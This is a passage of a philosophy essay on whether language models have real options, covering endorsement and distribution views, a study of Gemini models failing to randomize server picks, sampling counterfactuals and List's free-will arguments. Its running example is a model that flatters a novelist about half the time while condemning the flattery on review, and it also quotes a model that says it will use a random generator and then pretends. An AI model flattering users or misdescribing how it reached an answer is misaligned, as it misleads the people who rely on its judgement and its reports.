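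One might reply that we should use what the model would have endorsed before the training, but this starting point is harder to find for a language model than for a person. Sen pointed out that people who live with long deprivation often adjust their desires to what seems possible, and we can sometimes work out what they would want in better circumstances. A base model, however, continues text in any voice, and the assistant that approves or disapproves of replies is largely a product of later training. We could compare two stages of that training, but there is no obvious reason to treat the earlier stage as the model's real values.

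Jones and Sugden's proposal does better here. Training one model doesn't change what a reasonable person might choose, so the refusal still counts as an option and blocking it is still a loss. But the system's own reflection no longer plays any part. It is also unclear what "reasonable person" should mean for a model. People can reasonably refuse to work all night because they need sleep, but we don't know which reasons like this, if any, apply to a model.

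### Luther's other option

In the sixteenth century, Martin Luther had to reaffirm or renounce his criticism of the Roman Catholic Church. He reaffirmed it and allegedly said, "Here I stand; I can do no other." The philosopher Daniel Dennett used this example in 1984 to argue that free choice doesn't require alternatives. As List explains, Dennett thought we regard Luther's act as free because Luther was its author, even though he apparently couldn't have acted otherwise.

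List disagrees about what Luther was unable to do. He thinks Luther could have recanted, but only by abandoning his values, which Luther wasn't prepared to do. In his view, Luther had two options and strongly rejected one. List supports this partly with a paper he wrote with Wlodek Rabinowicz, which treats alternative possibilities and endorsement as two separate intuitions about free will.

The endorsement view would give Luther a single option, which is a more literal reading of his words than List's. But it also makes his stand less impressive, because we admire him for refusing to recant when he could have. If he had lost his voice and couldn't have recanted, his failure to do so would have shown nothing about his convictions.

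Sen's fasting man would also reject eating on reflection, so on the endorsement view eating is not one of his options. That makes it hard to say how he differs from the starving woman. List's reading keeps the difference, because an alternative remains an option even when the person rejects it.

Unlike Luther, who never recanted, the model flatters users half the time. If flattery is not an option for the model, then the model regularly does something it has no option of doing. That isn't absurd, since people hiccup without having the option of hiccuping. But if options had to survive reflection, nobody could ever choose something they would reject on reflection. A diner who orders a third dessert, knowing they will regret it, makes this ordinary kind of mistake and has surely taken one of their options.

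The diner seems to differ from the unwilling addict in whether their better judgement could have changed what they did. Both reject what they did, but the diner might have stopped if a friend had raised an eyebrow, while the addict might not. We could test the model for this by asking it to be honest, or by telling it that the novelist is about to pay for 5,000 printed copies. If the flattery then disappears, the model was able to avoid it, and the flattery looks like the diner's third dessert. If the model keeps flattering users at the same rate while condemning every instance, it looks more like the addict. The model rejects the flattery in both cases, so its endorsement can't determine whether flattery was an option.

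### Which options exist and which are worth having

On a simpler account, an agent's abilities determine which options it has, and whether it would endorse an option helps determine how much that option is worth to it. Flattery is then one of the model's options, though a poor one. This agrees with Sen about dreadful alternatives. It also partly answers Berlin, because training a model to disapprove of a reply makes that reply worth less to the model but leaves it as an option.

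Part of Berlin's problem remains, because if value depends on endorsement, a company can still make a model's options more valuable by training it to approve of whatever options it has. The fasting man shows that a rejected option can be valuable too. He would never choose to eat during the fast, but if someone locked away his food, he would lose the chance to do what he cares about. Something similar might be true of a model that values honesty and resists an easy chance to flatter. So even as a measure of value, endorsement has to allow for options that matter because the agent turns them down.

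Still, endorsement is better suited to the smaller role, because we can then say that the model could have flattered the novelist, that it did, and that by its own standards it shouldn't have. On the full endorsement view, we can't consistently say all three.

### Sampling the review as well

Endorsement has a further problem even if it is used only as a measure of value. The model's review of its reply to the novelist is also sampled from its policy, so another sample might have produced a different verdict.

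Suppose we show the model each of its three replies 100 times, in separate conversations, and ask whether it stands by the reply. It endorses the mixed review 95 times, the blunt verdict 60 times and the flattery 20 times. The number of options then depends on the endorsement rate we require, which the model's answers don't determine. The model has one option if we require at least 90%, two if we require a majority, and three if we require at least 10%.

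We could avoid choosing a threshold by reviewing each reply only once, but then the option set would depend on chance. If we treat those rates as probabilities and the reviews as independent, the probability that the model endorses all three replies is 0.95 × 0.60 × 0.20, or about 11%. It endorses only the mixed review about 30% of the time, and only the mixed review and the blunt verdict about 46% of the time. About 2% of the time it endorses none of the replies and so has no options.

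A majority vote over many reviews gives a steadier result, but it is the same as setting the threshold at 50%. Even 100 reviews leave some doubt about the blunt verdict, since 60 out of 100 is consistent with a true rate of about 50% to 69%. More reviews would narrow this range but wouldn't settle whether 60% is enough.

The temperature matters as well. If the verdict is a single word, "yes" or "no", the softmax formula gives the following rates of endorsement:

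| Reply | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed review | 99.7% | 95% | 81% |
| Blunt verdict | 69% | 60% | 55% |
| Flattery | 6% | 20% | 33% |

With a threshold of two thirds, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 makes the blunt verdict an option. With a threshold of 30%, raising the temperature to 2 makes flattery an option. The endorsement view was supposed to make options depend on what the system endorses, but an operator can still add one by changing a setting, as under the support view.

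The wording of the question would probably affect the rates too. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), explaining to a model how introspection might work raised its sensitivity to planted concepts from 0.3% to 39.2%. It may also matter whether the model thinks the reply is its own. Wang and colleagues cite a study by Khullar and others, which found that models judge an action more favourably when it appears to be theirs. So the model might condemn the flattery if we said another chatbot wrote it, but defend it if it appeared in the model's own turn.

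A defender could ask for deeper reflection, in which the model reviews its reviews. Frankfurt's critics noticed a similar regress. In *Free Agency* (1975), Gary Watson asked why a desire about other desires should have any special authority, since it is only one more desire. Frankfurt answered that a person can commit to a desire decisively, so that no higher-order question remains open. The model may come close to this with the mixed review, if it keeps endorsing that review no matter how often or in what words we ask. Reviews of the blunt verdict might split 60 to 40 again in a second and third round.

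## An agent told to pick a server at random

On the distribution view, an agent chooses a set of probabilities over its actions, so randomness is part of the choice and not the nuisance it is for the endorsement view. We can test the distribution view on a task where the best choice is a set of probabilities.

Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, gave several of Google's Gemini models such a task. The researchers, mostly at Google DeepMind, told the model that it was a security patrol agent guarding four servers, A, B, C and D, and that it had to choose one to inspect. They instructed it to give each server an equal chance, so that an attacker couldn't learn its habits and exploit them. They sent this prompt 1,024 times in separate calls, so the model had no record of its earlier picks.

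Suppose the attacker has watched for long enough to know the agent's probabilities. An attack fails only if the agent happens to inspect the server under attack, so the attacker does best to go for the server with the lowest probability, and succeeds with probability

1 − min(p_A, p_B, p_C, p_D)

The four probabilities add up to 1, so the smallest can't be more than 0.25. Equal chances therefore limit the attacker to 75%, and any other set of probabilities allows the attacker more.

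Gemini 3 Flash's picks would have let the attacker succeed 96.6% of the time, compared with 99.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Gemini 3.1 Pro inspected C in 70.0% of the calls, B in 29.7%, A in 0.2% and D in 0.1% (one call). Gu and colleagues calculated the attacker's success rates from these frequencies, without running a real attack. This method slightly overstates the danger, because in a limited sample the least frequent server usually falls below its true share. With a perfectly fair agent, the calculated success rate would have averaged about 77%.

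### Digits, directions and bell curves

The models also failed simpler tests. Gu and colleagues asked two Qwen and two Gemini models for a digit from 0 to 9, a number between 0 and 1, or a number from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They calculated the probability that a perfect sampler would miss the target distribution by as much as each model did, and the highest was about 2 × 10^−42. The models overused certain numbers, such as 7 and 42, and certain parts of the continuous ranges.

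Some of the favourites depended on the order of the list. Given "left, right, up, down, fire", a model preferred "up", but when the list began "up, down, left, right", it preferred "left" and "right". The third item was a favourite both times, and C is also the third server, but this is too little evidence for a rule.

Changing the temperature or the truncation settings didn't solve the problem. If two servers have scores z_A and z_B, the softmax formula makes the odds between them exp((z_A − z_B) / T), which are even only if the scores are equal or the temperature T is infinite. An infinite temperature would also make every other word in the vocabulary equally likely, so temperature is a poor tool for this. When Gu and colleagues tried temperatures up to 10, high settings brought the picks closer to the target, but the models still failed the tests and increasingly broke the required format.

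Reasoning didn't help much either. The models described the target distribution correctly and then just named a number. In one such passage, Gemini 2.5 Flash picked 7 and called the choice "random enough for this operation". Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B gave 42 every time it had to pick a number from 1 to 100.

The base models came much closer to choosing uniformly. Gu and colleagues read the probabilities of the ten digits directly from two versions of OLMo 3. The version trained to reason gave the digit 3 a probability of 69.4%, while the base version gave every digit between 5.7% and 13.6%. By the entropy measure used earlier, the trained version had about 2.7 effective alternatives out of ten, and the base version had about 9.6.

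Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found the same pattern in three families of small open models. They measured error by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences between the actual and target probabilities. For Gemini 3.1 Pro's server picks, this distance is about 0.50, meaning that half the picks would have to move to a different server to match the target. The three base models had average errors of about 0.2 on a set of simple targets, while the versions trained to follow instructions had errors of 0.34, 0.45 and 0.54.

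Jang and colleagues also varied how much of the weight change from instruction training they applied to a model, from only part of it to somewhat more than all of it. For OLMo 2, the error was 0.24 with none of the change, 0.32 with all of it and 0.41 with 125% of it. In another model family, a lot of extra training on code, without instructions, did not increase the error. Instruction training therefore seems to cause much of the problem, although even the base models were unreliable on targets with five outcomes.

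### Do newer models do better?

Newer models did no better overall in the server test. Gemini 3.0 Pro came closer to the bell curve than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but still failed by a wide margin. Size doesn't seem to help either. *Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) reports that larger models without special training sampled no better than a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. Later models may do better.

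Training aimed at the problem works better. Arabi and colleagues had the small Qwen model answer the same prompt many times and rewarded each answer x by

2 × (q(x) − p(x))

Here q(x) is the target probability of x, and p(x) is the share of the other answers in the group that are also x. Suppose that in a group of 64 answers to the server prompt, 45 are C, 18 are B and one is D. Each C gets 2 × (0.25 − 44/63), or about −0.90, and the lone D gets 0.50, so training makes C rarer and D more common.

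Before this training, the model gave heads a probability of 0.678 for a coin that should land heads one time in 200. Afterwards it gave 0.041, still about eight times the correct probability. On types of distribution not included in the training, the typical error was still 0.38 higher than a perfect sampler's.

A much easier remedy is to put a random number in the prompt. When Gu and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B the number 0.639 and seven colours to choose from, it multiplied 0.639 by seven, rounded the result down to 4, and took the colour in position 4, counting from zero. With four servers, the same method gives 2.56, which rounds down to 2, so the model would pick server C. Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters passed the test on digits this way, and those with at least 8 billion also passed the test on the bell curve.

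Models that could run code also did well if the code's random number generator started from a fresh number each time, such as the current time. When the models had to invent the starting number themselves, the bias came back.

### The option that was missing

On the support view, all four servers were options for Gemini 3.1 Pro, since it inspected even D once. The action-space view counts the same four, and the endorsement view probably does too, because none of the 1,024 answers is a mistake by itself. The model erred in the proportions of its answers, which only the distribution view treats as something an agent can choose.

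We can apply Schwarz's test for options to whole distributions by asking whether some change in the agent's beliefs and desires would produce a given distribution. The agent could presumably inspect D every time if told to, just as GPT-4o always output 5 when told to in Jang and colleagues' tests. But the server prompt included a request for equal chances and an explanation of why they were desirable, and the chances still weren't equal. If that information and aim together don't produce the even distribution, it is hard to think of beliefs and desires that would.

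The models don't seem to lack understanding. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to answer A with a probability of 0.7 and B with a probability of 0.3, it answered A in all 200 calls. When they swapped the probabilities, it switched from A to B but still didn't mix the two. Yet when they asked it to state the probabilities of the outcomes in one answer, its average error across five tasks was only 0.03.

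A random-number tool would therefore add an option without adding a server. The new option counts under the distribution view but not under the support view, where the agent has four options with or without the tool. The difference matters in practice because the tool could reduce the attacker's success rate from 99.9% to 75%.

However, the same example shows how easily the distribution view can be taken too far. Gemini 3.1 Pro had probabilities of roughly 0.002, 0.297, 0.700 and 0.001 for the four servers, but it would be odd to say that it chose those probabilities when its instructions called for different ones. Every policy gives some set of probabilities, so we need a further reason to say that the agent chose that set.

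### What randomising is good for

In *Why Be Random?*, the philosopher Thomas Icard (2019) imagines a more general version of such a tool, a coin of any bias that an agent can flip without using any resources. The agent can then choose from Δ(A), the set of all probability distributions over its set of actions A, instead of only from A. With four servers, we can picture Δ(A) as a solid with four corners, where each corner represents the certainty of inspecting one server and the centre represents an equal chance of inspecting each.

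For an agent that simply maximises expected utility, the larger set is no improvement. If δ is a distribution and δ(a) is the probability it gives to action a, then

EU(δ) = Σ δ(a) × EU(a)

The expected utility of randomising is a weighted average of the expected utilities of the actions in the mix, so it can't be higher than the best of them, and it equals the best only if they are all equally good. Suppose the patrol agent wants to block as many attacks as possible and thinks the attacker will choose A with a probability of 0.4, B with 0.3, C with 0.2 and D with 0.1. It can expect to block 40% of attacks if it always inspects A, 35% if it flips a fair coin between A and B, and 25% if it gives all four servers equal chances.

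This argument assumes that the attacker's probabilities stay the same whatever the agent does. In the server test, the attacker learns the agent's distribution first, so the value of a distribution is its smallest probability. That is 0 if the agent always picks the same server and 0.25 if it picks each of the four with equal probability. The equal mixture is therefore worth more than the average of the four pure choices, which is 0. Icard sets such cases aside because randomising trivially helps when an opponent sees your strategy before moving.

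His more surprising argument requires no opponent. A driver will meet 35 stop signs. At each one there is a 10% chance that a police officer is watching, and a ticket costs 20 units. Wear on the car from K stops costs 1.1^K units in total. The best plan is to stop 32 times and drive through three times, in any order, which has an expected cost of about 27.1. But a driver who can't remember earlier signs can't follow this plan. Without randomizing, such a driver can only always stop, at a cost of 28.1, or never stop, at an expected cost of 71. Driving through each sign with a probability of 0.1 has an expected cost of about 27.4, which is better than either.

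In another of Icard's examples, an agent watches flips of a coin that lands heads either 99% or 90% of the time, and has to keep guessing which. It can remember only its current guess. Without randomising, its best strategy is to guess 99% until the first tails and 90% from then on. After 100 flips, this guess is right about 68% of the time, but by 500 flips it is hardly better than chance, because even the 99% coin will almost certainly have landed tails by then. If the agent instead switches back to 99% with a probability of about 3% each time it sees heads, it is right about 77% of the time, however long it watches. The random switches partly make up for its inability to remember how rare tails have been.

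The patrol agent also lacks memory, because every call starts afresh. With a record of its picks, it could rotate through A, B, C and D and inspect each equally often, but an attacker who noticed the rotation would succeed every time. Gu and colleagues also found patterns in picks made with memory. When the prompt listed all the earlier picks, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose each digit nearly equally often but tended to avoid digits close to its latest pick. When the prompt gave only the last pick, it mostly jumped between 7 and the low digits 1 and 2.

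Some animals can randomize without a tool. In a study that Icard describes, pigeons earned food by balancing their pecks on a left and a right key. They learned to alternate when they had to balance single pecks, and to repeat left, left, right, right when they had to balance pairs. The ideal pattern for balancing runs of three is eight pecks long, and no pigeon found it. Instead, almost all of them learned to peck in a way that eventually passed a series of statistical tests for randomness.

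People also produce more convincing random sequences when they play a competitive game for money than when an experimenter asks them to be random. Gu and colleagues asked for randomness, which people find harder, while Arabi and colleagues' training is more like rewarding the pigeons with food.

### Jeffrey's probabilistic options

Jeffrey, who devised the marksman example, also treated options as sets of probabilities, but for a different reason. In standard decision theory, an agent that chooses an option becomes certain of it. As Schwarz explains, agents usually can't be this certain. Someone who decides to eat a berry might eat a blueberry or a poisonous one, or might get struck by lightning first. Jeffrey represented the chosen option by the probabilities that the person gives to these outcomes after deciding. He treated learning similarly, so that looking at a cloudy sky makes it very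 probable, but not certain, that it is cloudy.

Schwarz thinks this is partly right, but he objects that Jeffrey can't explain where the probabilities come from. Suppose a robot's command to move left works 80% of the time, and otherwise the robot stays put. On Jeffrey's account, the robot has the option of moving left with probability 0.8 and staying put with probability 0.2. If it learns that the floor is probably slippery, an option with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 may replace this one. To choose well, the robot has to know which options it has now. Its designers could write a formula covering walls and slippery floors, but the robot should also be able to discover for itself when the command tends to fail.

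Schwarz's bare labels, from the chess case, fill this gap. The robot can learn how likely each result is after it chooses a given label, so Jeffrey's probabilities can describe what the robot expects from an option instead of serving as the option itself.

For the patrol agent, the distribution view is ambiguous because the probabilities could be the agent's expectations, as they are for Jeffrey, or how often the model actually picks each server, which is what Gu and colleagues measured. A model might expect to pick evenly and still pick C 70% of the time. The even distribution would then be an option according to its expectations, but not in fact. With access to its past picks, the model could learn that naming a server "at random" usually leads to C, and that using a random-number tool leads to each server about a quarter of the time. It couldn't learn this across separate calls with no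 memory.

### Choosing to randomise

Game theorists call a distribution over actions a mixed strategy. Zollman (2020), in *On the normative status of mixed strategies*, defines it by the agent's choice to be less certain about its own action than it could be. If Julie doesn't know what she will order for lunch tomorrow because she hasn't decided yet, she doesn't have a mixed strategy, but she would have one if she finished deliberating and chose to let a coin flip decide.

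By this definition, a model that calls a random-number tool when it could have written "C" may well be using a mixed strategy, but a model whose picks vary because training left it with a probability of 0.70 for C and 0.297 for B is not.

Zollman finds it difficult to justify preferring a mixed strategy to every action in it. Suppose a traveller can book a short trip with a tight connection or a longer, safer one, and knows only that the chance of a delay is between 20% and 70%. The short trip is worth 1 without a delay and 0 with one. The long trip is worth 0.6 with a delay but only 0.2 without one, because it is annoying to have booked it for nothing. A cautious traveller might compare each plan's lowest expected value over that range, which is 0.30 for the short trip, 0.28 for the long trip and 0.39 for a fair coin flip between them. The traveller would therefore choose to flip the coin.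 But if it lands on the short trip, the lowest expected value drops to 0.30, and the traveller would prefer to flip again or not to have heard the result.

Zollman thinks that poor memory may provide the strongest case for randomising, but sees a similar instability there. In a well-known example, a driver should turn at the second of two identical barns but can't remember whether one has already gone by. Turning at the second barn is worth 3, turning at the first is worth 0, and never turning is worth 1. The best plan is to turn at each barn with probability 1/4, which is worth 9/8. Zollman points out that on reaching a barn, the driver should think there is a 3/7 chance that it is the second, so turning for certain is worth 9/7. This seems better than the plan, but valued from the same position, the plan is also worth (4/7 × 9/8) + (3/7 × 3/2) = 9/7. The driver therefore gains nothing by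 abandoning it, and the case for randomising is stronger than Zollman suggests.

The patrol agent has no reason for regret either, as long as the attacker can't see the result of the draw. If the attacker can see it, the draw is useless. Zollman concludes from cases like this that randomising usually helps by keeping other people uncertain, and that the agent's own uncertainty is only a side effect. A poker player can decide when to bluff by looking at a card the opponent can't see instead of flipping a coin. Similarly, the patrol agent could choose its server based on some feature of each request that is hidden from the attacker and varies evenly. On each request it would then pick a particular server with probability 1, and the attacker would still succeed only 75% of the time. Gu and colleagues' prompts were identical, so they contained no such feature.

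A model can intend to randomise without doing so. One Gemini model planned to use an internal random number generator and then wrote "Let's pretend the random number is 7." Unlike a model whose answers merely vary, it seems to have been trying to randomise, but the passage contains no source of randomness.

Frequencies that follow the target when it changes are better evidence of control. When Jang and colleagues swapped the target probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, GPT-4o's frequencies didn't follow. Qwen3-32B matched changing targets when it had a random number to use, even uneven ones such as left 0.2, right 0.4, up 0.3 and down 0.1.

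Icard notes that an agent that lets a coin determine its action gives up some of its authority over that action. If the patrol agent uses a random-number tool and the result is D, the agent has chosen to give D a one-in-four chance, but it hasn't chosen D over C. The distribution view describes this case well. It is less convincing for the assistant that had a 0.30 probability of declining to write the reference. To say that the assistant chose that probability, we would need evidence that it could have made refusal more or less likely, and that it settled on 0.30 for a reason.

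## A reply that can be reproduced from its random seed

The random-number tool that would have helped the patrol agent probably doesn't produce truly random numbers. Almost all computers are deterministic, so they imitate chance with a pseudo-random number generator, a program that starts from a number called the seed and repeats a fixed calculation. The sampler that picks a language model's words usually works this way too. If a model declines a request, someone who knows the seed can rerun the program and get the same refusal, which makes it hard to see how the model could have complied.

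A toy random number generator might multiply the current number by 21, add 47, and keep the last two digits. The seed 57 gives 1,244, so the next number is 44. From 44 we get 971, which leaves 71, and from 71 we get 38. Dividing by 100 turns these into 0.44, 0.71 and 0.38. Anyone who starts from 57 will get the same list, even though the numbers look haphazard. Real generators use much larger numbers and better formulas, and their seed may just be the time at which the program runs.

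### From the seed to the reply

In the reference case, the assistant's reply depended on which interval a single random number fell into. The Gumbel-max method produces the same probabilities in a different way that makes it easier to ask what a model would have done in other circumstances. Suppose the assistant can answer the manager's request with only one of two words, "comply" or "decline".

The network first gives each word a score, here 1.0 for "comply" and 0.3 for "decline". The generator then supplies a number u between 0 and 1 for each word, and the program turns it into noise:

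noise = −ln(−ln u)

With the seed 57, the first number is 0.44, which becomes noise of about 0.2 for "comply". The second is 0.71, which becomes about 1.1 for "decline". The program adds the noise to the scores and picks the word with the highest total. The total is 1.2 for "comply" and 1.4 for "decline", so the model declines.

The formula has this form so that, with fresh noise each time, each word is chosen with exactly its softmax probability. For "decline" that is e^0.3 / (e^1.0 + e^0.3), or about 0.33. The toy generator comes close to this, with 36 of its 100 possible seeds making the model decline (if we treat a zero as infinitely low noise). Seed 58 gives noise of about 0.8 and −0.8, so the model complies.

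Suppose the manager had added that the worker has become more careful, and that this would have raised the score of "comply" to 1.5. Whether the model would still have declined depends on the noise. With the same noise, the total for complying is 1.7 and the total for declining is 1.4, so the model is certain to comply. With fresh noise, it declines with probability e^0.3 / (e^1.5 + e^0.3), or about 0.23.

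A third answer applies when someone knows that the model declined but has no record of the noise. Raising the score of "comply" can only switch the model's choice to "comply", so any noise that makes the model decline after the change would also have made it decline before. The probability that it would still have declined is therefore 0.23 / 0.33, or about 0.70. With the toy generator, 24 of the 36 seeds that led to declining still do so after the change.

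| What we carry over from the actual case | Probability of still declining |
|---|---|
| The exact noise | 0 |
| Only the fact that the model declined | 0.70 |
| Nothing | 0.23 |

### What "it might have answered differently" means

These answers roughly match three ways of modelling a language model, which Beckers calls literal, idealised and Gumbel-based (*Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, 2025).

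On the literal interpretation, the model includes its random number generator and seed. Each prompt then has one possible reply, and the probabilities only measure our ignorance of the seed. "It might have answered differently" means we couldn't have predicted the answer.

Beckers objects that this makes the answer depend on irrelevant details. Suppose a program takes its seed from the clock, and we ran it on a Tuesday. On the literal interpretation, if we had given it another prompt, its reply would have differed from the one it would have given to that prompt on a Wednesday.

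The design of the sampler also affects whether a reply would have changed. Suppose the sampler draws a single number between 0 and 1. For the original request, it complies below 0.67 and declines above. If it also puts "comply" first for the changed request, it complies below 0.77, and a model that declined before has a 70% chance of still declining. But if it puts "decline" first for the changed request, it declines only below 0.23. Every number that led to declining is above 0.67, so the model would now certainly comply. Both samplers decline 33% of the time before the change and 23% after it, so we couldn't tell them apart by counting replies. In a similar example from Beckers, the same two probabilities are consistent both with the output certainly changing and with it certainly staying the same.

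On the idealised interpretation, each draw is a basic chance event with no underlying cause. To find out what the model would have answered to another prompt, we run it on that prompt, which gives 0.23. We learn nothing further from the actual reply. Beckers prefers this interpretation because it fits how people intend such programs to work. It is also practical, since anyone with access to a model can apply it.

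The Gumbel-based interpretation comes from methods published in 2025 by Chatzi and colleagues and by Ravfogel and colleagues. Both groups use the actual reply to infer what the noise could have been, then reuse that noise with the new prompt, which gives 0.70. This favours replies close to the actual one. For instance, if the model had complied with the original request, it would be certain to comply with the changed one. Under the general rule, which Beckers calls counterfactual stability, a different reply is possible only if the change raises its probability by a larger factor than the actual reply's.

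Beckers regards this as a useful bias for some purposes, such as comparing several models with fewer samples. But it makes it harder to find a small change to a prompt that would have led to a very different answer. The bias can also be extreme. If a model picks one of a thousand equally likely numbers, and the new prompt doesn't change the probabilities, stability requires that it would still have picked the same number. On the idealised interpretation, the probability of that is one in a thousand.

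Another problem is that the noise belongs to a word, not an action. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, imagine a text adventure in which an agent meets a bear and types "2", which means hiding. In another scene the agent meets a lion, and "2" means facing it. Reusing the noise from the first scene makes "2" more likely in the second, even though hiding from the bear suggests that the agent is cautious. They propose classifying the action as cautious or courageous and carrying over that classification instead. In their tests on a text game, short biographies and online comments, this kept the meaning of the model's actions more consistent than reusing the noise did.

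The discussion so far concerns a changed prompt, but people who ask whether an agent could have done otherwise usually keep the situation the same. Supposing that the manager sent exactly the same request changes nothing, so on all three interpretations the model gives its actual reply with probability 1. The claim that the model might have complied with the very same request must therefore be about the moment before the draw. It is true on the idealised interpretation, since "comply" then had a probability of 0.67, and false on the literal one, since the seed was already 57. The program's intended use is a good reason to ignore the seed when we study the model's general behaviour, but a weaker reason to think that this particular run could have ended differently.

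### Eighty answers at temperature zero

At temperature zero, a model always takes the word with the highest score. It uses no noise or seed, so it should give the same answer every time. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, describes sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model gave 80 different answers, and the most common one came up 78 times.

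All the answers had the same first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". After that, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

The differences begin with rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. In ordinary computer arithmetic, adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding, while subtracting first gives 0.1. A server handles many users' requests together in a batch, and the software splits up its sums differently for batches of different sizes, which slightly changes the scores. If two words are nearly tied, this can change which one scores higher, and the answers diverge from there.

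Thinking Machines Lab found that, for the calculations a language model needs when it answers, a graphics chip gives identical results each time it receives an identical batch. The lab attributes the variation in answers to batch size, which changes with the number of other people using the server, rather than to the common explanation that the chip's many parts finish their work in an unpredictable order. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) also names varying batch sizes as the largest source of the variation. When the lab changed the software so that the order of additions no longer depended on the batch, all 1,000 answers were the same. In a separate speed test, the lab's improved version took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26.

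This variation comes from outside the model and the sampler, because the weights and the prompt were the same in every run and the sampler drew no random numbers. A recorded seed may therefore not be enough to reproduce a reply on a busy server. On the support view, if we count what the deployed system can produce, it had at least 80 options at temperature zero, and the repair to its arithmetic left it with one. That is a strange result, because the repair removed only the influence of other users' traffic.

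The case also shows that whether a system is deterministic depends on what we include in its description. The output is always the same given the full set of requests that the server is handling, but several outputs are possible given only one user's prompt. List argues that people can have alternatives in a deterministic world for a similar reason.

### Alternatives at the level of the agent

In *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, List starts from the observation that we can describe the same system at different levels. A physicist might give the position and speed of every molecule in a room, or just the temperature. Many arrangements of molecules have the same temperature. Similarly, many brain states could realise the same psychological state, such as wanting chocolate and believing there is some in the kitchen.

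He then builds a toy model that is deterministic at the lower level, where each detailed state leads to exactly one next state. He groups up to three detailed states into each coarser one. Two detailed states in the same group may lead to different groups at the next step, which gives the coarser state two possible continuations. The same system is therefore not deterministic at the higher level.

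The toy generator fits this pattern. At the lower level there are 100 states, one for each seed, and each leads to a single reply. When we describe the assistant as an agent, we mention the manager's request and how strongly the assistant leans towards complying, but not the seed. All 100 lower-level states therefore count as the same state at the agent level, and because 64 of them lead to complying and 36 to declining, both replies are possible at that level.

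List thinks the higher level is the right one for questions about choice. We find out whether unemployment is real by consulting economics and sociology, and its absence from quantum mechanics doesn't count against it. Similarly, we should find out what people can do by consulting our best theories of human behaviour, which describe people as choosing between several options. In his paper on AI, List applies the same reasoning to artificial systems, so a system that counts as a choosing agent can have alternatives even if its algorithms are deterministic.

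The Finnish philosopher and psychologist Frank Martela has used similar conditions to argue that some existing systems have free will. Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will* summarises his 2025 study, which examined two agents built on language models: Voyager, which plays Minecraft, and Spitenik, a fictional killer drone with the cognitive abilities of today's drones. Martela concluded that both have goals, make genuine choices and control their actions, and that understanding and predicting them requires assuming they have free will. He thinks this applies broadly to current agents that use language models.

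Martela calls this "functional" free will and distinguishes it from "physical" free will. List broadly agrees with his approach but rejects the distinction, because it could suggest that functional free will is a lesser kind. For List, free will exists only at the level of agents, so there is no physical kind to compare it with. *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* holds instead that List's conditions establish only functional autonomy, the ability to pursue fixed goals flexibly. On its account, free will in a strong sense also requires the ability to revise one's ultimate goals, which no current system has. The paper also warns that if functional autonomy counted as free will, developers could escape blame by claiming that "the system decided, not us".

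Martela's argument from prediction is stronger for goals than for alternatives. Knowing what Voyager is trying to build and which tools it has helps a lot in predicting what it will do. It is less clear that we also need to assume it could have done something else in the same state. We would predict its behavior in much the same way if someone fixed its seed or set its temperature to zero.

### Alternatives or ignorance?

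The obvious objection to List's argument is that the seed still exists even if a description leaves it out. *No Easy Compatibilism*, a 2025 philosophy paper, makes this objection with a video game. In some situation A, as far as the player can see, either B or C could come next. But the line of code that produces A this time leads only to B. Another line could have produced A and would have led to C, but it isn't running. A player who learned this would rightly conclude that C was never a real alternative. The seed 57 plays much the same role as the line of code.

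The paper builds on Peter van Inwagen's Consequence Argument. Van Inwagen starts from the premises that nobody has a choice about the distant past or the laws of nature. If determinism is true, the past and the laws together entail everything anyone does, so nobody has a choice about what they do either. The argument needs a rule called Beta: if we have no choice about p, and no choice about whether p leads to q, then we have no choice about q. Critics found a counterexample to Beta, and van Inwagen revised the argument. For the assistant, the seed and the request take the place of the past, and the program takes the place of the laws. The assistant chose neither its seed nor its program, and together with the request they entail that it declines.

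List has replied that the Consequence Argument confuses two levels, because having a choice belongs to the level of agents while the premises are about physics. *No Easy Compatibilism* answers that the levels can't be fully separated. It makes sense to say that someone had a choice about whether there was an electron in a particle collider, for instance if pressing a button put it there. List also holds that the physical facts fix the facts about agents, so to get an alternative, he has to stop holding some facts about the past or the laws fixed. Other philosophers do this openly and defend doing so, but the paper finds no such defence in List.

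Several other critics question the same connection between levels. In *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon?*, Gebharter (2019) takes up List's challenge to show that determinism in physics would rule out doing otherwise at the level of agents, arguing from assumptions that List's own approach requires. *Compatibilist Libertarianism* uses an example involving an atomic slit to argue that physical information can matter to what an agent is able to do. In *On the Foundations of the Problem of Free Will*, Galeazzi and Rendsvig accept that List's two-level model is formally consistent but don't think it is a satisfactory philosophical position.

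List's best reply to the charge of ignorance is that whether a higher level is deterministic depends only on that level. For an agent, it depends on whether the agent's state, described as an agent's state, settles what happens next. This seems right as far as it goes. Even if the operator displayed the seed on a screen and everyone could predict that the assistant would decline, the request and the assistant's leanings would still leave both replies open, because a seed is neither a belief nor a desire. So the openness at the higher level is a fact about the system, and it would remain if we knew everything.

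However, such a fact need not give anyone an alternative. Suppose someone buys a scratch card with "no prize" printed under the coating. If we describe the buyer only as the owner of a scratch card, both winning and losing are possible, even if we have X-rayed the card. But the owner of this card can't win with it. The coarser description covers what can happen to card owners in general, not what this owner can bring about.

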